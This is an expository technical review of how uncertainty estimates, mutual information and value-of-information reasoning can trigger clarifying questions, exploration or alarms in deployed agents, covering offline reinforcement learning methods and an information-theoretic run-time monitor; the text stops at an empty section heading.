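# Uncertainty and mutual information as triggers for corrective action in deployed agents

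## How an estimate of uncertainty can drive an agent's actions

An agent is a system that repeatedly observes its surroundings, acts on them and observes the result. Examples include robots, driverless cars and assistants built on language models. Developers train agents on past experience, and the agents eventually meet situations that the experience did not cover. Engineers use the term *distribution shift* for the difference between training conditions and conditions in use. *Learning for Robot Decision Making under Distribution Shift* (Paudel, 2022) describes robots that do well in simulation but worse in the real world, where their failures can become dangerous. One remedy is for the agent to estimate its uncertainty as it works and use that estimate to decide whether to carry on, ask someone, look something up or hand over control.

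Suppose a traveller tells a software assistant to book a flight to London on Friday. Two flights match the request. One is cheap but leaves at six in the morning and stops in Brussels. The other is direct and leaves at noon but costs twice as much. The assistant can buy a ticket, ask which flight the traveller prefers, or stop and leave the purchase to the traveller.

Suppose a travel assistant is 55% confident that the noon ticket is the right one. With *training-time regularisation*, its developers set its degree of caution before release, for example by penalising costly mistakes until it learned to favour refundable tickets. Its uncertainty on the day does not change that caution. With *passive monitoring*, the assistant buys the ticket and logs its 55% confidence, which someone may read after the money is spent. In a *closed loop*, the estimate changes the action, and the result of the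 action updates the estimate. Here, the assistant asks the traveller first, the reply raises its confidence to 98%, and it then buys. The rule that starts the question, such as asking when confidence is below 80%, is a *trigger*. *Corrective action* is anything a trigger may start, including a search, a handover or a different choice of action.

Researchers draw these lines in slightly different places. Paudel sorts methods for robots into offline ones, which engineers apply before deployment, and online ones, which run while the robot works. The offline group includes domain randomisation, in which engineers vary the simulated training environments widely and hope that the real one will resemble some of them. The online group includes both alarms and responses. In one online method, a vehicle looks up how well it has detected pedestrians at a given place before and, if the record is poor,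 hands the driving to a human. For language models, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *From Passive Metric to Active Signal*, distinguish a score attached to a finished output from a signal used to intervene while the model is still working. Training can also serve this purpose, since developers can train a model to abstain when it is unsure. According to Zhang and colleagues, a run-time trigger needs no retraining but depends on the model's existing ability to correct itself, whereas training takes more resources at the outset but gives the model a firmer grasp of its own uncertainty.

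### Uncertainty in bits

The usual measure of uncertainty is *entropy*, which comes from information theory. If a quantity Y can take several values y with probabilities p(y), its entropy is

H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y),

and the unit is the bit. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. If the assistant gives the noon flight an 80% chance of being the right one and the early flight 20%, it has 0.72 bits of uncertainty left; at 95% it has 0.29, and at 100% none.

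*Conditional entropy*, H(Y | Θ), is the uncertainty about Y that remains, on average, after one learns the value of a second quantity Θ. *Mutual information* is the size of the drop:

I(Y; Θ) = H(Y) − H(Y | Θ).

It is the same in both directions, so that Θ reveals as much about Y as Y does about Θ, and it is zero when the two are independent. Moving one term across gives an identity that comes up constantly in work on uncertain agents:

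total entropy = mutual information + average remaining entropy.

The identity becomes useful when Θ represents which model of the task is right. Suppose an agent has two models, assigns each the same probability of being right, and uses each to predict which of two actions, A or B, is correct.

| Model 1's probability for A | Model 2's probability for A | Total entropy | Mutual information | Average remaining entropy |
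|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |
| 50% | 50% | 1 bit | 0 | 1 bit |
| 90% | 10% | 1 bit | 0.53 bits | 0.47 bits |

In every row the two predictions average to fifty-fifty, so the total uncertainty is 1 bit, and an agent that looked only at the total could not tell the rows apart. When each model assigns all its probability to a different action, learning which model is right would remove all of the uncertainty, so the full 1 bit is mutual information. The mutual information is zero when both models give each action a 50% probability, because the uncertainty would remain even if the agent learned which model was right. Most real cases resemble the last row.

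*Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning* (Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues, 2011) applies the identity to active learning, where a learner chooses which examples it wants someone to label. Ideally, it would choose the example whose label most reduces the entropy of the model's parameters. Computing that reduction directly takes about N × M trial updates of the model for N candidate examples with M possible labels, and the entropy of a large set of parameters is hard to estimate. Because mutual information is symmetric, the same quantity equals the entropy of the predicted label minus the label's average entropy across plausible settings of the parameters. This can be computed from the predictions alone, without trial updates. The method is called BALD, for Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement, because it picks the example on which plausible models make confident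 predictions that disagree with each other.

The subtraction matters because, as Houlsby and colleagues explain, a learner that chooses examples by total entropy keeps returning to those that are noisy or lie on the boundary between two classes, where one more label teaches it little. An agent triggered by total entropy will probably have the same problem and repeatedly ask people about outcomes that are inherently random.

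An engineer can also compute mutual information without involving a model's parameters, by measuring it between an agent's actions and the observations that follow them. A drop in it suggests that the actions no longer have their usual effects.

### Uncertainty that information can remove

More information could reduce *epistemic* uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge, but not *aleatoric* uncertainty, which comes from chance or noise. Much of the machine-learning literature uses the identity to separate the two, treating mutual information as the epistemic part and the average remaining entropy as the aleatoric part. This separation would help an agent because different uncertainties call for different responses. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) matches a missing fact with a search or a handover, and an ambiguous request with a clarifying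 question.

Lin and colleagues class the ambiguous request as aleatoric uncertainty, which information should not reduce, yet a clarifying question reduces it at once. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, treat such cases as a sign that the distinction between reducible and irreducible uncertainty does not hold for agents that can converse. Their example is a user who asks when the first Harry Potter film came out without naming a country. The uncertainty looks aleatoric because no amount of knowledge about cinema yields a single answer to the question as asked. But a chatbot can ask which country the user means, so the uncertainty was reducible all along. Kirchhof and colleagues cite a finding that 56% of the test questions in Natural Questions, a collection of real Google queries, contain similar ambiguities.

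The proposed solution comes from an older argument in engineering. An uncertainty counts as epistemic while the agent intends to ask about it and aleatoric once the agent stops asking. It becomes epistemic again if the agent finds another question to ask. On this view, the two labels depend on which uncertainties someone plans to reduce, rather than on a fact about the world.

Researchers disagree about how to measure epistemic uncertainty. When two models are certain of opposite actions, mutual information is as high as it can be. But some researchers measure epistemic uncertainty by how many models remain plausible, and with only two left, they would call it close to minimal. Separating epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty can also fail in practice. Kirchhof and colleagues report experiments across a wide range of methods in which the two estimates rose and fell together, with rank correlations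 between 0.8 and 0.999, so at the upper end of that range one estimate adds almost nothing to the other.

They would keep the words, since they accept that the distinction is useful during training, especially for choosing which data to collect, but they ask authors to define what they mean by it. For a deployed agent, it is probably more practical to ask which of its available actions would reduce the uncertainty, and by how much. An agent that can't ask anyone or search for information may as well treat all of its uncertainty as noise.

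### Where the estimate comes from

These calculations all require probabilities. Four ways of getting them are common, and they differ mainly in what access to the model they need and how much computation they use. The table draws on Lin and colleagues and on *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (Matsnev, 2026).

| Method | Access needed | Cost of each estimate | Main weakness |
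|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement among several models | Several trained models, or variants of one | One run per model, plus the training | Expensive for large models; misses uncertainty that comes from tools or surroundings |
| Repeated sampling from one model | Text output only | One run per sample | Cost mounts with every step of a task |
| Output probabilities | The probability of each token (word or part of a word) | One run | Many commercial services withhold them |
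| Self-report | Text output only | One run | Overconfidence |

The mutual information used in BALD can be computed directly only from disagreement among several models. A deployed language model has a single set of parameters, so, as Lin and colleagues point out, there is no disagreement to measure. Its mutual information is zero by construction, and all of its uncertainty is classified as aleatoric, even when it comes from gaps in what the model has learned. As partial substitutes, researchers train several small add-on modules for the same model and compare the results, or they feed the model its own earlier answers and check whether its later answers change, which should not happen if the model has a settled belief.

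With repeated sampling, the agent answers the same question several times and measures how much the answers agree. Comparing exact text would count "Paris" and "It's Paris" as different answers, so *semantic entropy* groups the samples by meaning and computes the entropy over the groups. This typically takes about ten samples, plus comparisons between pairs of them. Actions are harder to group than sentences, because differently worded database queries may return the same rows, and identical calls may return different results if something has changed in between.

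Agents that run on commercial services can use sampling. Lin and colleagues class it among the methods that need only text, which every such service supplies, so Matsnev goes too far in listing it as inapplicable there. The obstacle is that sampling is expensive, because ten samples at each of fifty steps require five hundred runs of the model.

Self-report is the easiest method because the agent states its confidence as a figure along with its action. Matsnev favours it for that reason but concedes that the figures run high. A single figure also doesn't show why confidence is low. Many products may look alike, or the user may not have said what size of shirt to buy, and the agent should ask the user only in the second case. *Calibration* is the agreement between stated confidence and the actual frequency of success, and Lin and colleagues show that good calibration at each step does not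 guarantee good calibration over a long task. Developers can also train a separate program to estimate uncertainty from a model's internal activity. This program runs quickly but needs access to the model's internals, and usually labelled examples of success and failure as well.

### When an answer is worth its cost

An estimate of uncertainty does not by itself determine what the agent should do. Decision theorists Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer, in a 1961 book, and Ronald Howard, in a 1966 article, showed how to decide whether to seek more information. The *value of information* is the expected loss that the information would prevent, and an agent should seek information when that value exceeds the expected loss from getting it.

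Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, turn the rule into a procedure for language-model agents. The agent holds a set of probabilities, b, over what the user might want. It works out V(b), the expected utility of the best action it could take immediately. Then it considers a question q. For each possible answer it updates the probabilities and finds the action that would then be best, and it averages the utilities of those actions, giving each answer its probability as a weight. The result is V_post(b, q), and

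VoI(q) = V_post(b, q) − V(b).

The agent asks the question q with the largest VoI(q) − c, where VoI(q) is the value of the information from asking q and c is the penalty for asking. When this difference is not positive for any question, the agent stops asking and acts.

Suppose a wrong booking costs 10 and a perfect answer costs 1. At 80% confidence, booking at once has an expected loss of 0.2 × 10 = 2, so the assistant should get the answer first. At 95%, the expected loss is 0.5 and the assistant should book. The break-even point is 90%. It would move to 99% if a wrong booking cost 100, and to 50% if it cost 2. Dong and colleagues call fixed confidence thresholds brittle because a threshold that suits one combination of stakes and costs is wrong for another. Reducing entropy is also a poor goal in itself, because an answer about seat colour might provide a full bit of information and be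 worth nothing.

Answers, including those from human helpers, are rarely perfect. *CAPTURE* (2026), a paper on personalised assistants whose stored memories an attacker may have corrupted, proves the corresponding rule for a choice between accepting and rejecting. An agent that will act on whatever answer it gets should ask only if its own error rate exceeds the answer's error rate plus the loss from asking, measured as a fraction of the loss from an error. For example, an agent that is right 80% of the time does worse by obeying an adviser who is right 70% of the time. If each error causes a loss of 10, obeying raises the agent's expected loss from 2 to 3, plus the loss from asking.

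Weighing the advice instead of obeying it removes the harm but brings no gain. If the agent and the adviser err independently, the odds still favour the agent's first choice by 24 to 14 when the adviser contradicts it (0.8 × 0.3 against 0.2 × 0.7). The agent therefore does the same thing whatever the adviser says, so the advice has no value. More generally, *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) states that an answer has no positive information value if it does not change the agent's beliefs, its authorisation to act, or the value of its later actions.

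If two such advisers both contradict the agent, the odds become 98 to 72 against its first choice. Consulting both reduces the expected penalty for error by only about 0.26 when an error carries a penalty of 10, which does not justify two questions at a penalty of 1 each. But the procedure of Dong and colleagues would miss this benefit even if asking carried almost no penalty. It looks only one question ahead, and the first question seems worthless by itself, so the agent would never begin.

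Their tests suggest that the rule works when the probabilities are reasonably accurate. One task was a version of Twenty Questions in which a correct guess at an animal earned 1 point and a correct medical diagnosis earned 10. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model from 2025, and a penalty of 0.05 points per question, the value-of-information agent scored 5.01, against 3.65 for the best rival after a search over nine settings. At a penalty of 0.10 it fell behind, with 1.38 against 2.28. At 0.20 it scored −0.96, whereas an agent that never asked questions would have scored 0. With accurate probabilities, the rule would do at least as well on average as never asking, because it can always choose not to ask. The shortfall probably comes from the language model's own probabilities, which Dong and colleagues found to be less well calibrated for diagnosis than for animals.

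The same reasoning applies to stopping and handing over as well as to asking. Lin and colleagues use *intervention advantage*, the expected utility if someone intervenes now minus the expected utility if the agent continues. A trigger based only on the probability of failure treats two runs alike if they are equally likely to fail, even when they need different responses. For example, an agent can close a file it opened by mistake, but it can't take back an email it sent to the wrong person.

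### Acting in order to learn

An agent can get information from a user's corrections as well as from answers to its questions. The agent in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) weighs asking first against acting and letting the user correct it.

Control engineers reached this idea much earlier. In 1960 the Soviet engineer Alexander Feldbaum described what he called *dual control*. As *State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference* (2026) recounts, a controller of an uncertain process must both steer the process towards a goal and disturb it to learn how it responds, so that later steering improves. Dynamic programming, which works backwards from the last step, can in principle find the best compromise, but the computation is generally too large. *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control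 and Learning* (2021) describes the compromise as one between *probing*, which improves the controller's knowledge, and *caution*, which keeps its actions safe while that knowledge is poor.

Bar-Shalom and Tse (1976), in *Caution, Probing, and the Value of Information*, give a small example. A controller must hold a quantity near zero for two periods while a constant force pushes it up by 3.5 each period. The controller knows everything except how strongly, and in which direction, its own input acts. Its best guess is that the input has no effect. A controller that acts on this guess applies no input, because input adds to the cost. It therefore learns nothing about the input's effect and applies none in the second period either. Four of the controllers in the comparison did this, at an average cost of 24.10. A controller that put a value on future information applied a first input of 2.40,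 observed the effect and used what it had learned, and its cost was 18.70. Bar-Shalom and Tse found by extensive simulation that the best first input was 1.67, for a cost of 17.60. The probing controller's first input was therefore larger than necessary, but it still achieved more than four-fifths of the possible reduction in cost.

The probing controller did worse on the other six problems. Ordinary inputs revealed the unknown effect by accident, and a simpler controller that did not account for future measurements beat the probing one every time, by up to 8%. Deliberate probing was worthwhile only where the controller would otherwise have learned nothing. Later theory identifies cases in which probing cannot help. If a linear system has quadratic costs and the controller's actions do not affect the accuracy of its later estimates, the controller can treat its best estimate as the truth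 and ignore the uncertainty around it.

Bar-Shalom and Tse also use the term "closed-loop" more strictly than most later writers on agents. They reserve it for controllers that take into account the information expected from later measurements when choosing an action, and they call a controller that only reacts to past measurements "feedback". An assistant that asks whenever its confidence falls below 80% is therefore a feedback controller, because its threshold does not depend on what the answer might be or whether it would change the booking. An assistant that computes the value of a question before asking it is closed-loop by their definition.

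## Caution learned in training compared with adapting in use: offline reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward over time. Where trial and error would be dangerous or expensive, as in driving or medicine, engineers can use *offline* reinforcement learning, in which the agent learns from a fixed record of what people or other programs did. Each entry gives a situation (the *state*), the action taken, the reward and the state that followed. The agent learns a *policy*, a rule for choosing actions, from these entries and cannot probe its surroundings before deployment.

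The main risk in offline reinforcement learning comes from actions that are missing from the dataset. Most methods estimate a *value* for each action in each state, which is the total reward expected from taking that action and then following the policy. A neural network produces a value for every action, including those it has no data on, and some of these values are far too high. Because the policy favours the action with the highest value, it tends to pick overestimated ones. Training also computes each value partly from the value of the next state, so errors spread to earlier states. An agent that could try an overestimated action would quickly find out that it was bad, but an agent training on a fixed dataset can't try it. Ma, Kang and colleagues (2022), in *Mutual Information Regularized Offline Reinforcement Learning*, report a badly constrained training run on a simulated walking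 task in which the values of all actions converged to about 3 trillion.

### Subtracting uncertainty from the reward

The usual remedy is pessimism about whatever the data do not cover, which is a form of training-time regularisation. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, first train a model that predicts what each action will lead to. They then train the policy inside that model, using a reduced reward:

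r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) − λu(s, a).

Here r(s, a) is the ordinary reward for action a in state s, u(s, a) is an estimate of the model's error for that state and action, and λ is the weight of the penalty. If λ is 2, an unfamiliar action with a predicted reward of 10 and an uncertainty of 3 scores 4, which is lower than the score of 5 for a familiar action with a reward of 6 and an uncertainty of 0.5.

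If u never understates the model's error and λ is large enough, a policy's total penalised reward inside the model is a lower bound on the total reward it will earn in reality. The proof bounds the harm from one wrong prediction by the error multiplied by the largest possible value of a state, so λ may have to be very large. If future rewards lose 1% of their weight per step, the simplest version of the proof requires a λ of 99 times the largest reward, and an uncertainty of 0.01 would cancel nearly all of that reward. In practice, Yu and colleagues estimate u by rules of thumb, so the lower bound is guaranteed only if those estimates don't understate the error.

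Their estimate is the variance that the model predicts, which can include aleatoric uncertainty. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes disagreement among several models as the typical choice, since it isolates the epistemic part. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) adapts the penalty to train controllers for real robots.

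A rival method, MOReL, uses a threshold instead of a penalty and ends an imagined episode when uncertainty exceeds it. Yu and colleagues prefer the penalty because it lets a policy take a few risky steps and return to familiar states. MOReL's threshold acts as a trigger only during training. With either method, the finished policy does not estimate its uncertainty.

### Regularising by mutual information

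Ma and colleagues pursue the same end with mutual information. Their method, MISA, starts from I(S; A), the mutual information between the states and the actions in the dataset. This quantity is high when the people or programs that produced the data acted differently in different states but predictably within each one. The dataset is fixed, so training can't change it. Training raises a lower bound on it, which depends on the policy and its value estimates. Apart from a constant, the bound is the average, over all recorded pairs of state s and action a, of

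log [ π(a | s) e^Q(s, a) / Σ π(a′ | s) e^Q(s, a′) ],

where π(a | s) is the probability that the policy gives to the action, Q(s, a) is the action's estimated value, and the sum runs over all the actions a′ available in that state. The fraction is the probability that the recorded action would have after one round of improvement, in which the policy shifts towards actions with high values. The term therefore constrains the direction of improvement, because the improved policy must still make the recorded actions likely.

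Suppose the data contain only action A in some state, and the policy is split evenly between A and B. A has an estimated value of 1, and B has an estimated value of 3 that no data support. One round of improvement would cut A's probability from 50% to 12%. The information term penalizes this drop, so training lowers B's value or makes A more probable. The term does not limit how much the agent learns from its surroundings in use, and the finished agent never computes it.

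Ma and colleagues tested MISA on D4RL, a standard collection of datasets on which random behaviour scores about 0 and an expert about 100. Over nine datasets of simulated running, hopping and walking, MISA scored a total of 742.9, compared with 698.5 for Conservative Q-learning, an established method that lowers the values of actions outside the data. Versions of MISA with looser bounds on the mutual information did worse. The version with the loosest bound, which rewards imitating the recorded actions but does not restrain the values, scored 254.4 and produced the values of 3 trillion. Ma and colleagues conclude that accurate estimates of mutual information are critical. However, a variant that estimated the information with a separate network, which in theory should have been more accurate, scored only 271.0, so the benefit probably comes more from restraining the values than from measuring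 information well.

### Why the best policy needs a memory

Pessimistic training can make an agent miss a better plan. *Offline RL Policies Should be Trained to be Adaptive* (Ghosh, Ajay and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that learns to cross a city from records that mostly cover main roads but include a few trips down a shorter side street. Pessimistic training keeps the agent on the main roads. A better plan is to try the side street and turn back if something is wrong, but the agent can follow that plan only if its behaviour depends on what it has observed along the way.

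Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021), in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, had already given the general argument. Limited data are consistent with several possible environments, which differ in situations the data don't cover. At deployment the agent enters one of them without knowing which, even if it can see the complete state at every step. Decision theorists call a problem with hidden facts a *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP. Ghosh and colleagues call this one an *epistemic POMDP*, because the fact is hidden only through a lack of data. They prove that a policy's average reward in the epistemic POMDP equals its expected reward in deployment, provided that the agent's probabilities for the environments are right. The best policy to learn from limited data therefore generally depends on what the agent has observed since deployment, because those observations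 are evidence about which environment it is in.

Consider an agent that must leave a room by one of two doors. The left door opens with probability 0.6 and the right with probability 0.4, and the other one is locked. After a failed try, the room looks the same as before. A policy without memory must therefore use the same odds every time. If it tries the left door with probability x, the average number of tries is

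0.6/x + 0.4/(1 − x).

The minimum is at x = 0.55. Ghosh and colleagues derive the general rule of trying each option in proportion to the square root of its probability.

| Policy | Average number of tries | Chance of never getting out |
|---|---|---|
| Always try the left door | Infinite | 40% |
| Toss a fair coin each time | 2 | 0 |
| Try the left door 55% of the time | 1.98 | 0 |
| Try the left door, then the right | 1.4 | 0 |

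The best random policy is barely better than tossing a coin. A failed try at the left door removes all of the agent's 0.97 bits of uncertainty, but only a policy with memory can use that information.

Standard methods tend to learn the first policy in the table, because some fixed choice is always best in an environment that the agent knows completely. Ghosh and colleagues demonstrated this with a task in which an agent had up to 20 guesses to identify the clothing in a photograph. After training on 10,000 photographs, a standard agent that guessed wrongly on a new one repeated the same guess until it had used all 20. An agent that ruled out its failed guesses did better.

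The advantage of memory can grow with the size of the problem. If an agent starts in the middle of a corridor, n steps from each end, and does not know which end has the exit, it needs 2n steps on average with memory. Ghosh and colleagues prove in the 2022 paper that an agent without memory needs at least n²/2. For n = 100, that is 200 steps with memory and at least 5,000 without.

Memory can also change whether caution is sensible. In an example from the 2021 paper, two environments are equally likely. One action earns 1 in the first environment and loses 2 in the second, another action does the reverse, and staying put earns nothing. Either risky action loses 0.5 on average, so an agent without memory should always stay put. But an agent with memory can try a risky action, see from the result which environment it is in, and earn 1 at every later step, for an average gain of 8.5 over ten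 steps.

### APE-V: reweighting several sets of values

Exact solutions require a probability for every plausible environment, which is out of reach for realistic tasks. The approximation in the 2022 paper is APE-V, short for Adaptive Policies with Ensembles of Value Functions. It uses several value functions, each of which stands for one plausible environment, and gives each a weight for how well it fits what the agent has seen in the current episode. Training repeats five steps:

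1. Draw an entry from the dataset and a random set of weights.
2. For each value function, compute the gap δ between the value it gave the action and the value implied by what followed, which is the reward plus the discounted value of the next state.
3. Multiply each weight by e^(−δ²) and rescale the weights so that they add up to 1.
4. Adjust each value function to shrink its gap, on the assumption that the policy will use the new weights from the next state onwards.
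5. Adjust the policy to favour actions with a high weighted average value.

In use, the weights start equal. After each action, the agent repeats the second and third steps and passes the new weights to the policy, but the networks don't change. If there are two value functions with squared gaps of 0 and 2, one observation moves the weights from 50:50 to 88:12.

This loop has no explicit threshold for engineers to choose. The agent adapts continuously, since every observation can shift the weights and the policy responds to any shift. Engineers would need a threshold if they wanted the agent to stop and call someone. APE-V is also closed-loop in the strict sense of Bar-Shalom and Tse, because the fourth step accounts for how later observations will change the weights. But reweighting helps only if at least one value function is roughly right.

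Ghosh and colleagues tested APE-V in a simulated room with four doors, where a photograph indicated which one was unlocked. APE-V had the highest success rate, and it often succeeded when only one of its five value functions had identified the unlocked door from the photograph. It also learned to try nearby doors first, which saved walking. Adding the same reweighting to an ordinary ensemble after training improved it greatly. A pessimistic ensemble did worse than one of its own members alone. It sometimes never tried a door, because its value functions disagreed about every direction and agreed only that standing still was harmless.

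In the other tests, the agents solved new mazes or controlled simulated bodies from the D4RL collection. The pessimistic baseline for the mazes was an ensemble that lowered its value estimates when they were uncertain. For D4RL, it was SAC-N, which uses the lowest of many value estimates. The D4RL data came either from a partly trained agent or from everything recorded while that agent was training.

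| Test | Pessimistic baseline | APE-V |
|---|---|---|
| New mazes solved, after 200 training mazes | 23% | 31% |
| New mazes solved, after 1,000 training mazes | 75% | 79% |
| Running, partly trained agent | 67.5 | 69.1 |
| Running, training record | 63.9 | 64.6 |
| Hopping, training record | 101.8 | 98.5 |
| Walking, partly trained agent | 87.9 | 90.3 |
| Walking, training record | 78.7 | 82.9 |

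Agents that ignored uncertainty solved 24% and 75% of the new mazes, so pessimism did not help there. The gain from adaptation is more convincing after 200 mazes than after 1,000, where it is about as large as the variation between training runs. The improvements on D4RL are small. Ghosh and colleagues suggest that these datasets seldom leave an agent several distinct possibilities to choose between. They describe APE-V as equivalent to the baseline on data that include expert behaviour, but SAC-N scored 1.3 to 6 points higher on all three of those datasets.

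### How much memory and pessimism contribute

*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2025) took the idea further, starting with an example of two slot machines. The first pays out half the time, and the data contain nothing about the second. An agent with a large enough penalty always plays the first machine, even if the second pays out 90% of the time. An agent with memory and no penalty tries the second machine briefly and then settles on the better one. Its small loss when the second machine is worse is outweighed by its large gain when that machine is better.

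The algorithm, NEUBAY, trains a policy with memory inside 100 learned models and applies no penalty to the reward. It still uses uncertainty during training, to end an imagined episode once the models disagree more than they do anywhere in the data. Many of these episodes run for hundreds of steps. This reduces overestimation, because a long episode relies more on the rewards the models predict and less on the estimated value of its final state.

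On the eleven D4RL movement datasets for which both methods have scores, NEUBAY averages 82.5 and APE-V averages 72.7. Across all twelve movement datasets, NEUBAY averages 80.1 and the best pessimistic method averages 83.6. NEUBAY's results depend heavily on the data. It is among the best methods on 5 of 11 low-quality datasets and 5 of 7 medium-quality datasets with moderate coverage, but on only 3 of 15 datasets that cover a narrow range of behaviour.

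Ni and colleagues also removed the memory and kept the rest, which is the most direct test of whether adaptation matters. The effect varied widely by task. The average score fell from 80.1 to 75.8 on the D4RL movement tasks and rose from 64.7 to 66.8 on a second collection of movement tasks. On four maze tasks, it fell from 43.2 to 1.3.

Ni and colleagues found a similar spread when they put the penalty back. A small penalty left the D4RL average almost unchanged at 80.4, and a large one cut it to 57.4. But on one hopping dataset, a penalty raised the score from 54.2 to 105.8. The right amount of pessimism differs between datasets. They chose NEUBAY's settings for each dataset by testing the finished policies in the simulated environment. This is common practice, but engineers can't do the same for a robot that is too risky to test.

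### When the first mistake is final

In *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Ni, Jain and colleagues (2026) generalise from these results. They argue that if a policy will keep improving after deployment, developers should train it for that purpose, an aim they call *adaptive offline reinforcement learning*. Such a policy needs a memory, must leave some probability on uncertain actions, and must revise its behaviour when those actions fail. They see a lasting drawback in strong pessimism, because an action that training has made almost impossible is rarely tried again, even if developers continue training the agent in use. They recommend a policy that decides when to explore by the value-of-information rule, applied to actions instead of questions.

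They acknowledge that existing benchmarks rarely measure whether a policy improves through interaction. Most tests of adaptability have used problems like the slot machines, or modified versions of familiar tasks. They propose scoring agents over several consecutive episodes in a range of environments, including some that have changed since the data were collected.

One argument for keeping conservatism as the first principle is that value estimates become unreliable outside the data. Ni and colleagues answer that long imagined episodes can also control this. The other argument is safety, where they concede more. They accept that conservatism suits high-stakes uses and that an adaptive policy may need a moderate amount of it, and the NEUBAY paper advises restoring the penalties where safety is critical.

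The safety argument is strongest when a first mistake cannot be undone. Memory helped in the two-door example because the agent could try the other door after finding the first one locked. If the wrong door opened onto an empty lift shaft, the agent could not try again, and the policy with memory would escape 60% of the time, the same as the fixed choice. If the room also had a slow but familiar staircase, the agent should use that instead.

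An adaptive policy with accurate probabilities would also take precautions against a fall, since its expected reward accounts for the fall. But it learns its probabilities from the dataset, which contains few disasters if the operators were careful. Models trained on such data might all wrongly predict that a fatal action is harmless, and then a penalty for disagreement among them would not discourage the action. Methods that keep a policy close to the recorded actions, such as MISA, are probably safer here, because they can steer an agent away from actions the operators avoided even without a model of why they avoided them. An agent could also ask an expert before acting, and some methods of asking have guarantees even when errors are irreversible.

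## Mutual information as an alarm: the Information Digital Twin

A policy trained with a pessimistic penalty or with MISA's information term gives no sign, once in use, of whether its training still applies. Engineers can get such a sign from outside the policy by recording what the agent observes, what it does and what happens next, and computing how closely the three remain related. *The Informational Cost of Agency* (Hafez, Reid and Nazeri, 2026) calls its version of this monitor the Information Digital Twin. A digital twin is usually a computer model that runs alongside a machine and copies its physical state. This one tracks only the statistics of the agent's interaction with its surroundings, so it needs no access to the policy's internals.

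The Information Digital Twin also needs no reward signal. Hafez and colleagues argue that reward is a slow indicator of trouble, because a policy can compensate for a noisy sensor or a worn joint for some time before its reward falls.

### A score for the whole loop

The monitor treats each step as a triple: the observation S, the action A and the next observation S′, which serves as the outcome. Its main score is *bipredictability*:

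P = I(S, A; S′) / [H(S) + H(A) + H(S′)].

The numerator is the number of bits that the observation and action together reveal about the outcome. The denominator is the sum of the entropies of the observation, action and outcome.

P cannot exceed 0.5. The numerator is the mutual information between (S, A) and S′, so it is at most H(S′) and also at most H(S, A), which is no larger than H(S) + H(A). The denominator is the sum of these two limits, H(S′) and H(S) + H(A), and the smaller of two numbers is never more than half their sum.

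In the simplest examples, the observation is a fair coin toss.

| Case | Numerator | Denominator | P |
|---|---|---|---|
| The action copies the observation, and the outcome equals it | 1 bit | 3 bits | 0.33 |
| The same, but the outcome flips 10% of the time | 0.53 bits | 3 bits | 0.18 |
| The action is a separate coin toss, and the outcome records both | 2 bits | 4 bits | 0.50 |
| The action never changes, and the outcome equals the observation | 1 bit | 2 bits | 0.50 |

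Noise in the outcome cuts P by almost half, and the monitor is meant to detect this kind of change. But a high P doesn't show that the agent is working well, since an agent that ignores its observations or has frozen can reach the maximum. The monitor therefore raises an alarm when P moves far in either direction.

When actions depend on observations, the denominator double-counts the bits that actions and observations share. This lowers the maximum P to between 1/3 and 1/2, depending on the strength of the dependence. Hafez and colleagues call this reduction the informational cost of agency. They measured an average P of 0.33 in 21 simulated running agents and regard a value near 1/3 as typical of agents in general.

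The monitor also computes forward uncertainty, H(S′ | S, A), and backward uncertainty, H(S, A | S′). Forward uncertainty should rise when the surroundings become less predictable, and backward uncertainty should rise when different actions start to have the same result. The last measure, ΔH, is forward minus backward uncertainty and is meant to locate the fault.

It is poorly suited to that purpose. Forward uncertainty is H(S′) minus the mutual information, and backward uncertainty is H(S, A) minus the same mutual information. The subtraction cancels it, leaving

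ΔH = H(S′) − H(S, A).

When the outcome in the coin example starts to flip, both uncertainties rise from 0 to 0.47 bits and ΔH stays at zero. The outcomes in a window are the observations shifted by one step, so H(S′) is almost equal to H(S). That makes ΔH roughly −H(A | S), where H(A | S) is the uncertainty about the action once the observation is known. The running agents had an average ΔH of −0.56 bits, mostly because their observations left about half a bit of uncertainty about their actions.

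In *A Mathematical Theory of Agency and Intelligence*, Hafez, Nazeri and colleagues (2026) report a ΔH of about zero for a simulated double pendulum and present this as the sign of a system without agency. By the same reasoning, any system without actions would score about zero. That paper also interprets −0.56 to mean that backward uncertainty is larger, which follows from the definition, while *The Informational Cost of Agency* says that forward uncertainty is larger.

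### Faults that leave the score unchanged

Entropy and mutual information depend on how often values occur together, not on what they mean. If a fault relabels the outcomes one-to-one, every measure in the monitor stays the same. Suppose a wiring fault makes a vehicle turn right when its controller commands left, and vice versa. Every turn would be wrong. In the coin example, the same kind of fault would make the outcome always the opposite of the observation instead of equal to it, but P would still be 1/3 and both uncertainties would still be zero. A sensor that reads too high by a constant amount would also leave the measures nearly unchanged, except where readings cross from one bin into the next.

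The monitor might still catch such a fault through its consequences. A vehicle that steers the wrong way soon reaches unusual places, which changes the entropy of its observations, but it may have hit something by then. A monitor that compared each outcome with a prediction learned before deployment could detect the reversed steering at the first turn.

The measures also don't capture meaning in conversation. In the theory paper, Hafez and colleagues computed P from word fragments in long exchanges between a small language model and three larger ones. P reacted to every kind of interruption they inserted, including contradictions and irrelevant remarks. It correlated with the similarity of successive texts in 85% of the 34 test conditions, but with another model's quality ratings in only 44%.

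### Signatures of faults in a robotic arm

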